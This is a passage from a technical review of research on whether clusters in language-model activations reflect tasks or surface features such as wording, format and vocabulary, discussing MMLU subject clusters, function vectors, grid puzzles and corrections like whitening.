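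Neither work measures how well a clustering of activations matches the known structure. The 2024 post proposes test problems but does not run them, and Michaud and colleagues instead measured how much each subtask depended on each neuron. It is unclear whether anyone has done this.

This experiment would be a stronger test of distances than any of those above. In the tree-shaped version, all the control bits are equally far apart in the input, so if related subtasks end up close together in the activations, the network must have learned that arrangement. The compositional version lacks this advantage, because inputs for the combined puzzle share control bits with inputs for its components. In either version, every subtask has the same two possible answers, 0 and 1, so neural collapse would tend to group the last layer's activations by answer. Any tree would be easier to find in earlier layers,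 or among inputs with the same answer.

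## Clusters in pretrained language models compared with dataset labels

A pretrained language model learns from text that doesn't come from a written rule, so researchers have to compare its clusters with labels that people made for other purposes, such as the subject of an exam question. A match with these labels is harder to interpret than a match with invented tasks, because prompts with the same label usually share vocabulary and style, and sometimes whole passages of text.

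Doimo and colleagues made this comparison with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They ran up to 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in all, through six openly available models: three sizes of Llama-2, two sizes of Llama-3, and Mistral-7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak by current standards. The model has to answer each question with A, B, C or D. The researchers put zero to five solved examples before each question, and also tested models they had fine-tuned on MMLU questions, without examples. At every layer, they clustered the last token's activations with the density-peak method described earlier.

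### Exam questions grouped by subject

Without examples in the prompt, the clusters matched the subjects poorly, and the best ARI was below 0.27. With five examples, the best ARI rose to 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B. In 75 of the 77 clusters in Llama-3-8B, more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. The same was true of 53 of 69 clusters in Llama-3-70B and 43 of 53 in Mistral-7B.

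The appendix repeats the analysis of Llama-3-8B with different levels of strictness in the test for real peaks:

| Test for real peaks | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 (70 clusters) | 0.72 (110 clusters) | 0.35 (69 clusters) |
| Default | 0.15 (34 clusters) | 0.82 (77 clusters) | 0.23 (34 clusters) |
| Strict | 0.02 (13 clusters) | 0.81 (57 clusters) | 0.05 (17 clusters) |

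The five-example score barely depends on this setting, but the strict test merges nearly everything in the other two columns. Accepting every local peak still leaves two large clusters in the map without examples, one mixing 22 subjects and the other 10. The main text and the appendix sometimes disagree. The main text reports a score of around 0.25 without examples, and the appendix reports five-example scores of 0.65 for Llama-3-70B and 0.53 for Mistral-7B, lower than the figures above.

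Doimo and colleagues then built a dendrogram from the clusters, labelling each leaf with the subject of most of its questions. With five examples, Llama-3-8B's tree had four large branches of related subjects: medicine and biology; philosophy, jurisprudence and moral disputes; mathematics, physics and chemistry; and machine learning and computer science. Similar groups appeared in the other models. For example, electrical engineering was often near physics, and economics near geography.

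The tree is evidence that distances between clusters track how related the subjects are, but Doimo and colleagues judged it by eye. A tree built from the 1,596 pairwise distances between 57 subjects will place some related subjects together by chance. The shuffling test described earlier would show how much of the arrangement is due to chance, if relatedness were defined by broad fields such as the sciences and the humanities.

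### Questions on one subject share their examples

The jump from 0.27 to 0.82 may simply reflect repeated prompt text, a much less interesting explanation than the one Doimo and colleagues give. They drew the solved examples from MMLU's development set, which contains exactly five questions per subject. They don't state outright that the examples came from the same subject as the question, but this is the usual practice with MMLU, and they call the longer prompts "contextually relevant". If so, every chemistry question in the five-example condition followed the same five chemistry examples, though apparently in varying order.

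We can estimate how much text two prompts on the same subject have in common. Suppose the examples are drawn at random without repetition, and an example is about as long as a question:

| Examples in the prompt | Average number shared by two prompts | Share of the prompt in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |

Only prompts on the same subject share examples, and their overlap rises with the number of examples, as the ARI does. The last token's activation draws on the whole prompt, and even a crude average of the words would be nearly the same for all prompts on a subject. Shuffling the examples would do little to separate these prompts, because the average ignores order. A network that had learned nothing about exam subjects might therefore produce tight clusters from them.

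Doimo and colleagues think instead that the longer prompt helps the model identify the subject more accurately and in earlier layers. Both explanations could be partly right. Both predict more clusters with more examples, but they predict different results when the examples don't match the question. If chemistry questions followed history examples, clusters based on shared text would group them with history questions. Another test would be to keep the subjects matched but draw new examples for every question from a larger pool. If the clusters stayed as clear, repeated text could not be the cause.

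The paper reports neither control. Its appendix repeats the study on about 6,700 questions from other sources, covering ten mostly scientific subjects and a school reading test. The ARI with five examples was again above 0.8 in the early layers of Llama-3-8B. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of MMLU's questions, but the repeat doesn't show what happens when the examples and the question come from different subjects.

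The differences between models also give some reason for doubt. If the clusters showed how well a model recognises what a question is about, we might expect stronger models to have better ones. Using the appendix's scores for all six models:

| Model | ARI with five examples | MMLU accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 66.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.80 | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.76 | 46.6% |
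| Llama-3-70B | 0.65 | 79.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.64 | 55.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 63.7% |

The weakest of the six models has clearer subject clusters than the strongest, which suggests that whatever produces these clusters has little to do with success at the exam. A model could recognise a subject perfectly without answering its questions correctly. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

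Doimo and colleagues do report a link between score and accuracy when the prompt contains no examples. The two Llama-3 models scored around 0.25, and the rest scored below 0.18. They describe the rest as less accurate, with under 56% of answers correct. But their accuracy table lists Llama-2-70B at about 66%, higher than Llama-3-8B, so the link isn't consistent here either.

The condition without examples gives the most trustworthy evidence on subjects, because two chemistry prompts then share only their content and the standard layout. It supports a much weaker claim, that questions tend to group by subject but those from different subjects mostly overlap. Clusters from the same broad field also tended to be close together in this condition and in the fine-tuned model. Shared examples can't explain that, or why physics is near chemistry in the five-example tree, since each subject has its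 own examples. Similar vocabulary could explain both.

### Why the early peak points to topic

The subject clusters are clearest early in the network. With five examples, the ARI peaked at layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 5 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 7 of 80 in Llama-3-70B. Without examples, Llama-3-8B had a broad plateau that lasted until layer 13. More examples made the peak higher, earlier and narrower.

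By layer 4, a model has had few steps to work out what a question requires, but enough to collect information about the words in the prompt. Words such as "molar" or "plaintiff" reveal the subject. We would therefore expect an early peak if the clusters reflect vocabulary, and the shared examples would strengthen that peak. An early peak doesn't prove that the clusters reflect vocabulary, since early layers might also identify a task from a few telling words. But in the grid puzzles mentioned earlier, where vocabulary plays no part, labels for the operation matched best at a much later layer.

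The baselines described earlier, averaged input embeddings and an untrained network, would help show how much of the ARI comes from words alone. The untrained network would be particularly useful with five examples, because its attention would also mix the repeated text into the last token.

Even perfect subject clusters would not show that the model separates tasks, because all 9,181 prompts require the same output, the letter of the correct option. Tasks could be defined more finely by the skill each question requires, but subjects don't correspond to skills. One chemistry question may require a calculation and another may require recall, while an economics question may require the same kind of calculation as the first. The existing clusters could be scored against labels for calculation, recall and reading comprehension. The ARI would probably fall, but the comparison would test task structure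 more directly.

Some of the same researchers had already found a hierarchy of clusters in image classifiers. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo and three co-authors found a single broad peak of density through most of the network. Separate peaks appeared only in the last few layers, arranged by how similar the image categories were. The hierarchy appears near the end in image classifiers and near the beginning in language models. This difference makes sense because an image classifier has to output the category, while a language model answering an exam question has to output a letter and no longer needs to separate the subjects once it has used the subject to find the answer.

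### From subjects to answer letters

The activations change abruptly around the middle of the network. In Llama-3-8B, their intrinsic dimension grew from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak near layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 with no examples in the prompt, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The number of clusters fell at about the same point. With examples, there were 60 to 70 clusters in the first half of the network and 10 to 20 in the second.

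The density estimates are least reliable near the peak in dimension, so the cluster counts there are less certain. But the number of clusters stayed low after the dimension fell again, so poor estimates are unlikely to explain the whole drop. The number of clusters dropped in all six models, while the peak in dimension was weaker in the Llama-2 family and absent in Llama-2-7B.

In the second half of the network, the fine-tuned models grouped questions by answer letter, so a law question and a physics question that both led to "B" would now be together. Between layers 20 and 30 of Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in each cluster had the same answer letter.

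The ARI between these clusters and the answers was only about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, 0.45 in Llama-3-70B and 0.2 in Mistral-7B. These numbers look low, but the models often choose the wrong letter. The main text describes the labels as the MMLU answers, which suggests that they are the correct letters. If the clusters perfectly followed the letter the model was about to output, the four letters were equally common, and mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong letters, the ARI against the correct answers would be

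$$\mathrm{ARI}=\left(\frac{4p-1}{3}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy. With the reported accuracies of 65%, 78.5% and 62%, this gives 0.28, 0.51 and 0.24. The measured values are only slightly lower, so they are about what one would see if the late layers were organised almost entirely by the model's own answers. One caption in the appendix says that the labels are the predicted letters, in which case this calculation doesn't apply and the match is much weaker. The reported purity of over 90% fits the first reading better.

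When the smaller models were given examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, the letter clusters almost disappeared. The ARI stayed below 0.05 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B with five examples, a single cluster held 70% of the questions in the last layers, yet the model was about as accurate as the fine-tuned version (66.5% against 65.6%). Two versions of a model can therefore do equally well on an exam even though only one has clear clusters by answer. The theory of linear networks allows such a difference.

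Doimo and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain how answer letters can be separable without forming clusters. An activation only has to be on the correct side of a boundary for the model to choose the right letter. If many activations are close to the boundaries, the letters are still separable, but a density method finds no empty space between them. Fine-tuning pushes the activations away from the boundaries. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B got 94.8% of its training questions right, so it was close to the conditions under which neural collapse occurs in image classifiers. Llama-3-70B, a more accurate model, showed clear letter clusters even without fine-tuning, with an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40 when it had examples in the prompt.

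Fine-tuning changed the late layers most. The researchers measured the fraction of each question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after training. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this fraction fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. The first half of the network kept more of its original arrangement, including the weak grouping by subject.

### Fine-tuning and dataset identity

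*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that uses no solved examples. It applies the same density-peak algorithm to ten base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights and ten fine-tuned versions of each, for a total of 110 models. The inputs were 9,974 prompts, about 1,000 from each of ten training datasets. Three datasets contain general instructions, two contain programming problems and two contain mathematics. The other three come from FLAN, a collection of older language tests, and cover knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

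These labels are closer to tasks than MMLU's subjects are, since writing code and answering a trivia question require different skills. But the ARI varied widely across layers and models, with no common pattern. The fine-tuned versions generally scored lower than the base models. Harada and colleagues show the scores only as curves, so the size of the drop is hard to determine.

The ten labels make a high ARI difficult to reach. If a model grouped the prompts perfectly into four sensible kinds of task (general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tests), its ARI would be only 0.48 with ten equally large datasets, because the two mathematics datasets have different labels. A label can also be too broad. The FLAN reasoning label combines science questions with tests of everyday physical knowledge and of what a pronoun refers to, so a model that separated these would get a lower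 ARI.

The last token of the prompt may add some instability. Each prompt consisted of a short heading followed by the instruction, and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, which could be a question mark in one dataset and a full stop or a piece of code in another. In early layers, these differences could dominate the activation and improve or worsen the match with the labels, depending on the model.

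Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of clusters and increased the intrinsic dimension, which began to diverge from the base model's a little past the middle of the network. Harada and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the model keeps fewer broad distinctions and represents finer differences within each group. They didn't treat a lower ARI as a sign of a worse model, and they conclude that ARI doesn't directly predict how well a model generates answers.

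They also examined the final layer of one model, OLMo-7B, with a nearest-neighbour test like Wu and Varshney's, measuring what share of each prompt's 300 closest prompts came from the same dataset. After fine-tuning on MathInstruct, the share fell for every dataset except the two mathematics datasets, MathInstruct and OpenMathInstruct. Training on one of the two sets of programming problems likewise drew the other set's prompts closer together. Training on reading comprehension made all the other datasets harder to tell apart.

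The mathematics result is weak evidence that the model treats the two datasets as related, since training on one affected the other differently than it affected the remaining eight. The result comes from only one model and one layer, and both datasets contain similar-looking text. The blurring also means that a map describes a model at only one stage of its training. A thousand examples of one kind of task can be enough to merge groups that the base model kept apart, even if the fine-tuned model can still do the other tasks.

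It is hard to say from these and the MMLU results whether fine-tuning generally sharpens or weakens clusters. In Doimo and colleagues' models, it sharpened the groups that the training rewarded, the four answer letters, while in Harada and colleagues' models it mostly weakened groups that the training did not reward the model for keeping. A researcher trying to recover the tasks in the original training mixture should probably start with the base model.

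### Clustering without labels

A study that relies on dataset labels can only confirm or reject groups that someone already had in mind. The alternative is to cluster the activations first and then work out what the members of each group have in common. Jeffrey Elman did this in *Finding structure in time* (1990), with a small recurrent network that learned to predict the next word of simple sentences. Hierarchical clustering of its activations separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although nobody had given the network those categories.

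The same approach works with a modern language model if we cluster the activation of every token in a large collection of text. The hard part is deciding what the clusters mean. Usually a person or another language model names each cluster after reading its most typical members. If 25 million activations are divided into 64 clusters, the average cluster has about 390,000 members, and the 20 closest to the centre make up 0.005% of them. Those 20 will nearly always have something in common, even if the rest of the cluster is a mixture. It would be better to read randomly chosen members, and to check that another reader can use the name to predict which new tokens belong to the cluster.

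A coherent cluster can also be useless for finding tasks. If every member is the word "in" after a verb, any judge will recognise the pattern, but no one can tell from it whether the model is translating text or adding numbers.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, encountered this problem when they looked for stages of reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI. They recorded its activations at a middle layer while it solved mathematics problems. Clusters of the raw activations mostly reflected individual words, and the assigned cluster changed from token to token at seemingly arbitrary points. In a separate demonstration with a much smaller model, they generated a text that moved from a football match to a rainstorm to a library. The raw activations for "and" from all three scenes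 were grouped together.

To get past the words, they trained a small network $f$ to compress all the activations up to token $t$, written $x_t$, into 128 numbers. A second network $T$ has to predict the next compressed state from the current one. Training minimises the prediction error

$$\mathcal L=\bigl\lVert T(f(x_t))-\bar f(x_{t+1})\bigr\rVert_1$$

where $\bar f$ is a slowly updated copy of $f$, used to stop the two networks from settling on a constant answer. The exact word changes unpredictably from one token to the next, while the kind of step the model is performing often lasts for many tokens. A state that is easy to predict should therefore keep information about the step and drop most of what is specific to the word.

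Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted these states into 64 clusters with k-means and merged nearby clusters into 12 families. GPT-5.4 then read typical passages from each cluster and family and named the groups, using labels such as restating the problem, symbolic manipulation, checking and case analysis. The researchers used three separate sets of problems, one each to fit, name and evaluate the clusters. In one solution, the model alternated between manipulating a polynomial and clarifying the question, tried a few values, and then wrote up its answer. The sequence of families followed these stages closely.

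To test the names more systematically, they had one language model describe the course of a solution from its full text, and another describe it using only the families active in successive stretches of 50 tokens. A panel of other models then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 5.74 over 100 solutions. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool that breaks activations into many rarely active features, scored 3.52, and a version designed to change more slowly over the text scored 4.86. The difference between methods is more informative than the 5.74 itself, because most solutions start by setting up the problem and end with an answer, so even a generic description would be rated somewhat similar.

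The names are less reliable than the clusters. When GPT-OSS-20B added the numbers from 1 to 11 one at a time, the active cluster was named "factor exponent bookkeeping", which has nothing to do with the sum. Merging clusters into families also produced an odd combination of a cluster for resolving ambiguous wording and one for recalling a known formula, both in the family described as clarification.

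Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested whether the clusters affect what the model does. They pushed the activation in the direction that moved its compressed state towards a chosen cluster. Pushing towards the formula cluster made the model use the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead of adding the numbers from 1 to 11 one by one. Pushing the activation away from the misnamed bookkeeping cluster had the same effect. For the numbers from 1 to 61, the model always used the formula, and no push made it add them one by one. In a larger test with 33 new prompts, pushing towards the cluster for ambiguous wording produced the expected behaviour in 30, compared with 20 for the best attempts with sparse autoencoder features.

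These are groups of steps within one kind of problem, so they can't show whether the model separates mathematics from translation. They are closer to the classification that Kaarel and co-authors asked for, which would identify the skill behind each token. But the clusters come from a second network trained to favour whatever changes slowly, so part of their structure may be due to that objective, and a different one would give different groups from the same activations. The objective also mattered when Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict whether another model would give in to a user's false claim. The states learned without labels did better than chance, but predictions improved when the researchers also trained the compression on examples labelled for that behaviour.

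## Experiments that separate the task from its wording and format

Clusters of exam questions could reflect vocabulary instead of the task. To tell the two apart, researchers need inputs in which the task and the surface vary independently. They keep the task fixed while changing the wording, format or layout, then keep the surface fixed while changing the task, and compare the average distances at each layer $\ell$:

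$$D_{\text{surface}}(\ell)=\mathbb E\bigl[d_\ell(x,x')\mid\text{same task, different surface}\bigr]$$

$$D_{\text{task}}(\ell)=\mathbb E\bigl[d_\ell(x,x')\mid\text{different task, same surface}\bigr]$$

For the four kinds of prompt from the first section, the distance between direct and multiple-choice sums counts towards $D_{\text{surface}}$, and the distance between direct sums and direct translations counts towards $D_{\text{task}}$. If a network encodes the format before the operation, $D_{\text{surface}}$ should be larger in early layers and $D_{\text{task}}$ in later ones. Pairs of invented instructions that differ by one symbol but specify different tasks also count towards $D_{\text{task}}$.

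A layer where $D_{\text{surface}}$ is larger than $D_{\text{task}}$ may still encode the task. We can check by taking a sum posed directly as the reference and testing whether its activations are closer to those of a multiple-choice sum or a multiple-choice translation. Both candidates differ from the reference in format, so the format adds about the same amount to both distances, and even a weak effect of the operation can show up. This matched comparison tests whether the operation affects the distances. For an algorithm that has to find the groups by itself, it matters more whether the operation outweighs the format, which we test by comparing $D_{\text{task}}$ with $D_{\text{surface}}$.

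### Grid puzzles grouped by layout, then by action

*ConceptARC at Scale* comes close to this design with 1,600 grid puzzles, each generated by a program with three parts. The layout sets up a scene, such as a hollow yellow rectangle and some red markers. The selector picks out objects, such as those inside the rectangle, and the action changes them, such as by colouring them green. Changing the selector to "objects above a reference object" gives a different puzzle with a similar scene and the same action.

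Each puzzle also belongs to one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", with 100 puzzles per concept. An independent annotator who saw only the puzzles chose the intended concept for 96.75% of them. If a model's activations don't group by concept, vague labels are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

The researchers took the averaged activations described earlier and centred them at each layer. They then computed the separation score separately for layout, selector, action and concept. Chance is 50% for this score.

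In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, layout had the highest score. Its score then declined gradually, while the score for action rose from 61.6% at layer 0 to 73.4% at layer 39. At that layer, the scores were 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector, so the layout still influenced the distances. Action remained the strongest label through the last layer, where it scored 70.5%. The other three language models showed a similar shift:

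| Model | Action score at layer 0 | Highest action score | Test grids solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61.6% | 73.4% (layer 39) | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.5% | 69.7% (layer 30) | 32.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 62.4% | 68.4% (layer 34) | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.9% | 67.9% (layer 20) | 45.4% |

The models with clearer grouping are not consistently better at the puzzles. Qwen3.5-9B has the second-highest action score and the lowest accuracy. VARC, a small network trained on the puzzles from scratch, learns one vector for each puzzle. These vectors scored 86.2% for action, far above any of the language models, although VARC solved only 17.6% of the test grids. The scores aren't fully comparable, because training adjusts VARC's vectors directly, whereas a language model computes its activations from the examples in the prompt.

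One possible explanation is that knowing the action is only part of solving a puzzle. A model that recognises "recolour something" still has to work out which objects to recolour, and the selector scores suggest that the choice of objects has less influence on the distances. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%, which is consistent with the model partly understanding the rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* describes the link between the clusters and the models' behaviour as correlational, and proposes pushing a puzzle's activation towards another cluster to see whether the model then applies that cluster's action.

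The concept labels do not fully explain why puzzles group by action. Half of the concepts, such as "inside and outside", concern which objects to select, so puzzles with the same action are spread across several of them. The action score in Qwen3.5-27B peaked at 76.0% among puzzles with these concepts, compared with 66.2% among puzzles whose concept is itself a kind of action.

The check on visual similarity mentioned earlier compared matched candidates. Both had the same layout, and under the strictest condition the pair also had to be in the quarter of eligible pairs with the most similar measured visual features. This restriction barely changed the score around layer 39 but lowered it substantially in early and late layers. Much of the apparent grouping by action in the early layers therefore reflects how the puzzles look.

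Unmeasured features could still matter at layer 39, because the prompt contains three solved examples and an action is often visible in the output grid. In a map of VARC's vectors, puzzles that colour objects in a checkerboard pattern form a cluster, with separate subgroups for pink and grey patterns. Matching puzzles on grid size, colours and the number of changed cells would not distinguish a checkerboard from stripes in the same colours. A stronger test would specify the same task in two forms that look almost nothing alike, such as a set of examples and a written instruction.

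### Task vectors and function vectors

Language models make this test possible because they can infer a task from either examples or instructions. Research on how they do this began with examples. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson described task vectors, which are activations that summarise the examples in a few-shot prompt and can guide the model's answer to a new input. Researchers typically take a task vector from the token that separates an input from its output, just before the model answers.

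Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024. These are built from the outputs of selected attention heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, set out the procedure. Take a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago, then ends with Egypt. For each attention head $a$, the researcher records its output at the last token and averages it over many such prompts, which gives $\bar a_t$ for task $t$. Next comes a prompt $\tilde p$ with the same examples but shuffled answers, so that Japan might be paired with Santiago. The researcher replaces the head's output with the average from the intact prompts and measures how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

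$$\text{effect}(a)=P(y\mid\tilde p,\;a:=\bar a_t)-P(y\mid\tilde p)$$

Todd and colleagues found that a small set of heads scored highly across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\text{top heads}}\bar a_t$$

Adding the function vector $v_t$ to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network can make the model name capitals even when the prompt contains no examples. Every task uses the same set of attention heads, so two function vectors differ only in what those heads output. Unlike with an ordinary average of activations, there is also evidence that a function vector affects the model's answer.

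### The same task from instructions and from examples

Davidson and colleagues extended the procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They tested it on 50 fairly simple tasks with several small open models, mainly from the Llama family. They generated candidate instructions with a larger Llama model and kept the five that worked best for each task. Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they used unrelated token sequences, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks as the uninformative prompts.

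In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither instructions nor examples from below 20% to above 50%. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the example vectors did. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share only 0.4 on average, about a tenth of the observed overlap.

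The cut-off at 20 may exaggerate the difference. The top heads for instructions had much smaller individual effects than those for examples, which suggests that more heads each contribute a little. Some heads just below the cut-off for one form could be above it for the other. Random variation in the ranking is less likely to explain the difference, since the top heads for instructions changed little with the length of the instruction or the kind of uninformative prompt.

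Within the shared heads, short and long instructions for a task produced more similar outputs than instructions and examples did. The outputs for the two forms became more alike in later layers, which is expected if the network gradually discards the form. However, these comparisons are all between versions of the same task. Showing whether the outputs group more by task or by form would also require comparing different tasks given in the same form.

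Adding both vectors to the activations gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in nearly every model. This could mean each contains information the other lacks, but part of the gain came from changing the activations by a larger amount, since adding one vector twice worked about as well in some models.

Davidson and colleagues then mixed the two procedures, using heads selected with one form and average outputs recorded with the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way round. Heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to carry some useful information when the model reads examples, and more than the heads that matter most for examples carry when it reads an instruction. With unrelated heads, or those with the smallest effects, accuracy was no higher than with no vector.

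In the OLMo-2 family, function vectors built from examples worked at every stage of training, while those built from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on human preferences. Several base models also became more accurate when given instruction vectors from their fully trained versions, sometimes nearly matching those versions. The base models could evidently carry out tasks that they were poor at extracting from an instruction, which fits the view that models recognise a task and execute it in separate steps.

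Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two forms do not produce a common task representation through function vectors, but they can't rule out one that their method doesn't detect. The method measures only attention heads at the last token, and the two forms might still produce a common representation in a later activation. *ConceptARC at Scale* cites two studies that suggest this is possible. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) used RSA to identify representations of some verbal concepts that stay similar across formats, even when the model answers incorrectly. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2026) found that QwQ-32B's representations of actions come to align across different wordings as it reasons about planning problems with disguised terminology. Clustering the same prompts could therefore produce two groups per task at one layer or stage of reasoning and one group at another.

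### Why simple properties dominate the distances

A format is often easier to detect than an operation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that this difference in difficulty alone can determine what a map of activations looks like. They trained networks to report several independent properties of each input through separate outputs. In the basic experiment, each input has 32 bits, the easy property is the value of one bit, and the hard property is whether the sum of four other bits is odd.

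They measured how well the value of a property $f$ predicts the activations. With $h$ centred and $W$ fitted by linear regression, the share of variance explained is

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x)-Wf(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}$$

As described in the first section, the easy property explained over half of the variance and the hard one about 5%. We can work out what these shares would do to a distance matrix if the format were the easy property and the operation the hard one. A yes/no property that is true of half the inputs and explains a share $v$ of the variance adds $4v$ to the squared distance between inputs that differ in it. If the remaining 45% of the variance is unrelated to either property, it adds 0.9 to every pair. With the total variance set to 1, the expected squared distances between two prompts are:

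| | Direct translation | Multiple-choice translation | Direct sum | Multiple-choice sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct translation** | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| **Multiple-choice translation** | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| **Direct sum** | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| **Multiple-choice sum** | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

A direct sum is much closer to a direct translation (distance 1.1) than to a multiple-choice sum (2.9). The operation still has a detectable effect in the matched comparison, where a direct sum is slightly closer to a multiple-choice sum (2.9) than to a multiple-choice translation (3.1).

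The misleading comparisons between whole networks from the first section have the same cause. Lampinen and colleagues found that using cosine distance in RSA didn't prevent them. In t-SNE plots, the hard property was fairly visible alongside one easy property but difficult to see alongside four.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy property almost immediately, but the variance due to that property kept growing, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap in variance between the two but did not close it. The rest of the bias seems to arise because a network can compute a hard property in many ways. For example, it can compute the parity of four bits through different intermediate steps, which produce different patterns of activation. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained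 the network on the hard property first and also counted all the variance due to the four relevant bits, not just their parity.

Other incidental facts about the training data had similar effects. Properties that were true of only 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult properties that were true of half. In transformers, properties reported earlier in the output sequence generally explained more variance, and in layers near the output, so did properties with more possible answers. A map of tasks might therefore give more space to a common task, or to one with many possible answers, for reasons unrelated to how the tasks are organised.

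The bias can reverse. In one experiment, a ResNet, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some small networks also slightly favoured the hard property after long training with dropout, which randomly switches off units. So we can't assume that the largest differences between activations always reflect surface features.

A property that accounts for little of the variance in the activations can also be important to the network's output. Shifting the activations along the direction for either property changed the network's answer about that property for every input, and it didn't affect the other answer unless the shift was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller shift. But such interventions can test only the directions a researcher has already found. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 perspective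 that if clustering or PCA is biased towards strong signals, it will also bias which directions researchers choose to test.

### Correcting for the surface

Whitening is the rescaling discussed earlier that gives the activations equal variance in every direction. It changes the squared distance to

$$d_w(x,x')^2=\bigl(h(x)-h(x')\bigr)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-h(x')\bigr)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and the small constant $\lambda$ limits how much the weakest directions are stretched. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the cosine version with $\lambda=0.001$ and a separate covariance matrix for each layer, though it compares directions related to safety, not tasks.

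There is good evidence that comparisons of activations can mislead when variance is uneven across directions. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stretched the activations of an image classifier in ways that left its function unchanged, as the invertible-matrix argument allows. The more uneven the stretch, the more the cosine similarities and nearest neighbours changed. In a constructed example from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), one dominant direction makes activations look like a simple sum of two concepts when they are not. Whitening lowers the misleadingly high fit to 0.509. Neither result shows that whitening improves a clustering of tasks.

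Whitening can also make the task hard to detect. Lampinen and colleagues' network had 64 units in its last hidden layer, and at most two directions could affect its two answers. Suppose each property has its own direction. After full whitening, the expected squared distance between two prompts of the same kind is 124, all of it from the 62 irrelevant directions. A difference in operation raises this to 128, as does a difference in format. The format no longer dominates, but if the irrelevant directions are roughly Gaussian, the squared distances between individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 22, so a difference of 4 is hard to see.

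With fewer prompts than dimensions, whitening can erase all differences in distance between prompts. For example, if 200 prompts vary along 199 directions, equalising the variance along all of them puts every pair of prompts at exactly the same distance. Researchers can avoid this by using a larger $\lambda$, estimating the covariance from many other prompts, or keeping only the strongest directions. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) kept 256 of 768 directions, which held 99.7% of the variance, before running k-means. The discarded directions could still contain a weakly represented task.

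A different kind of whitening adjusts the entries of the distance matrix rather than the activations. It accounts for the related errors in distances that involve the same input. In brain-imaging simulations, *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) found that this picked the correct model more often, especially when there were more experimental conditions. This whitening makes comparisons between matrices more reliable, but it doesn't remove a real effect of format.

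Another option is to delete the directions with the most variance. In word representations, these directions can encode how common a word is more than what it means, according to Mu and colleagues (2018), cited in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment*. When Lampinen and colleagues deleted the strongest directions from their network, its answers about the easy property got worse first, and it took more deletions to affect its answers about the hard property. Deletion therefore helps if the format is the easy property, but it erases the task if the task dominates. At layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B, where action had the highest separation score, deleting the strongest directions might remove much of the structure the researchers were looking for.

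A researcher who can measure the surface can subtract its effect specifically. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, did this with similarity matrices. If $K$ contains the similarities between activations and $K^0$ those between the raw inputs, the corrected matrix is

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0$$

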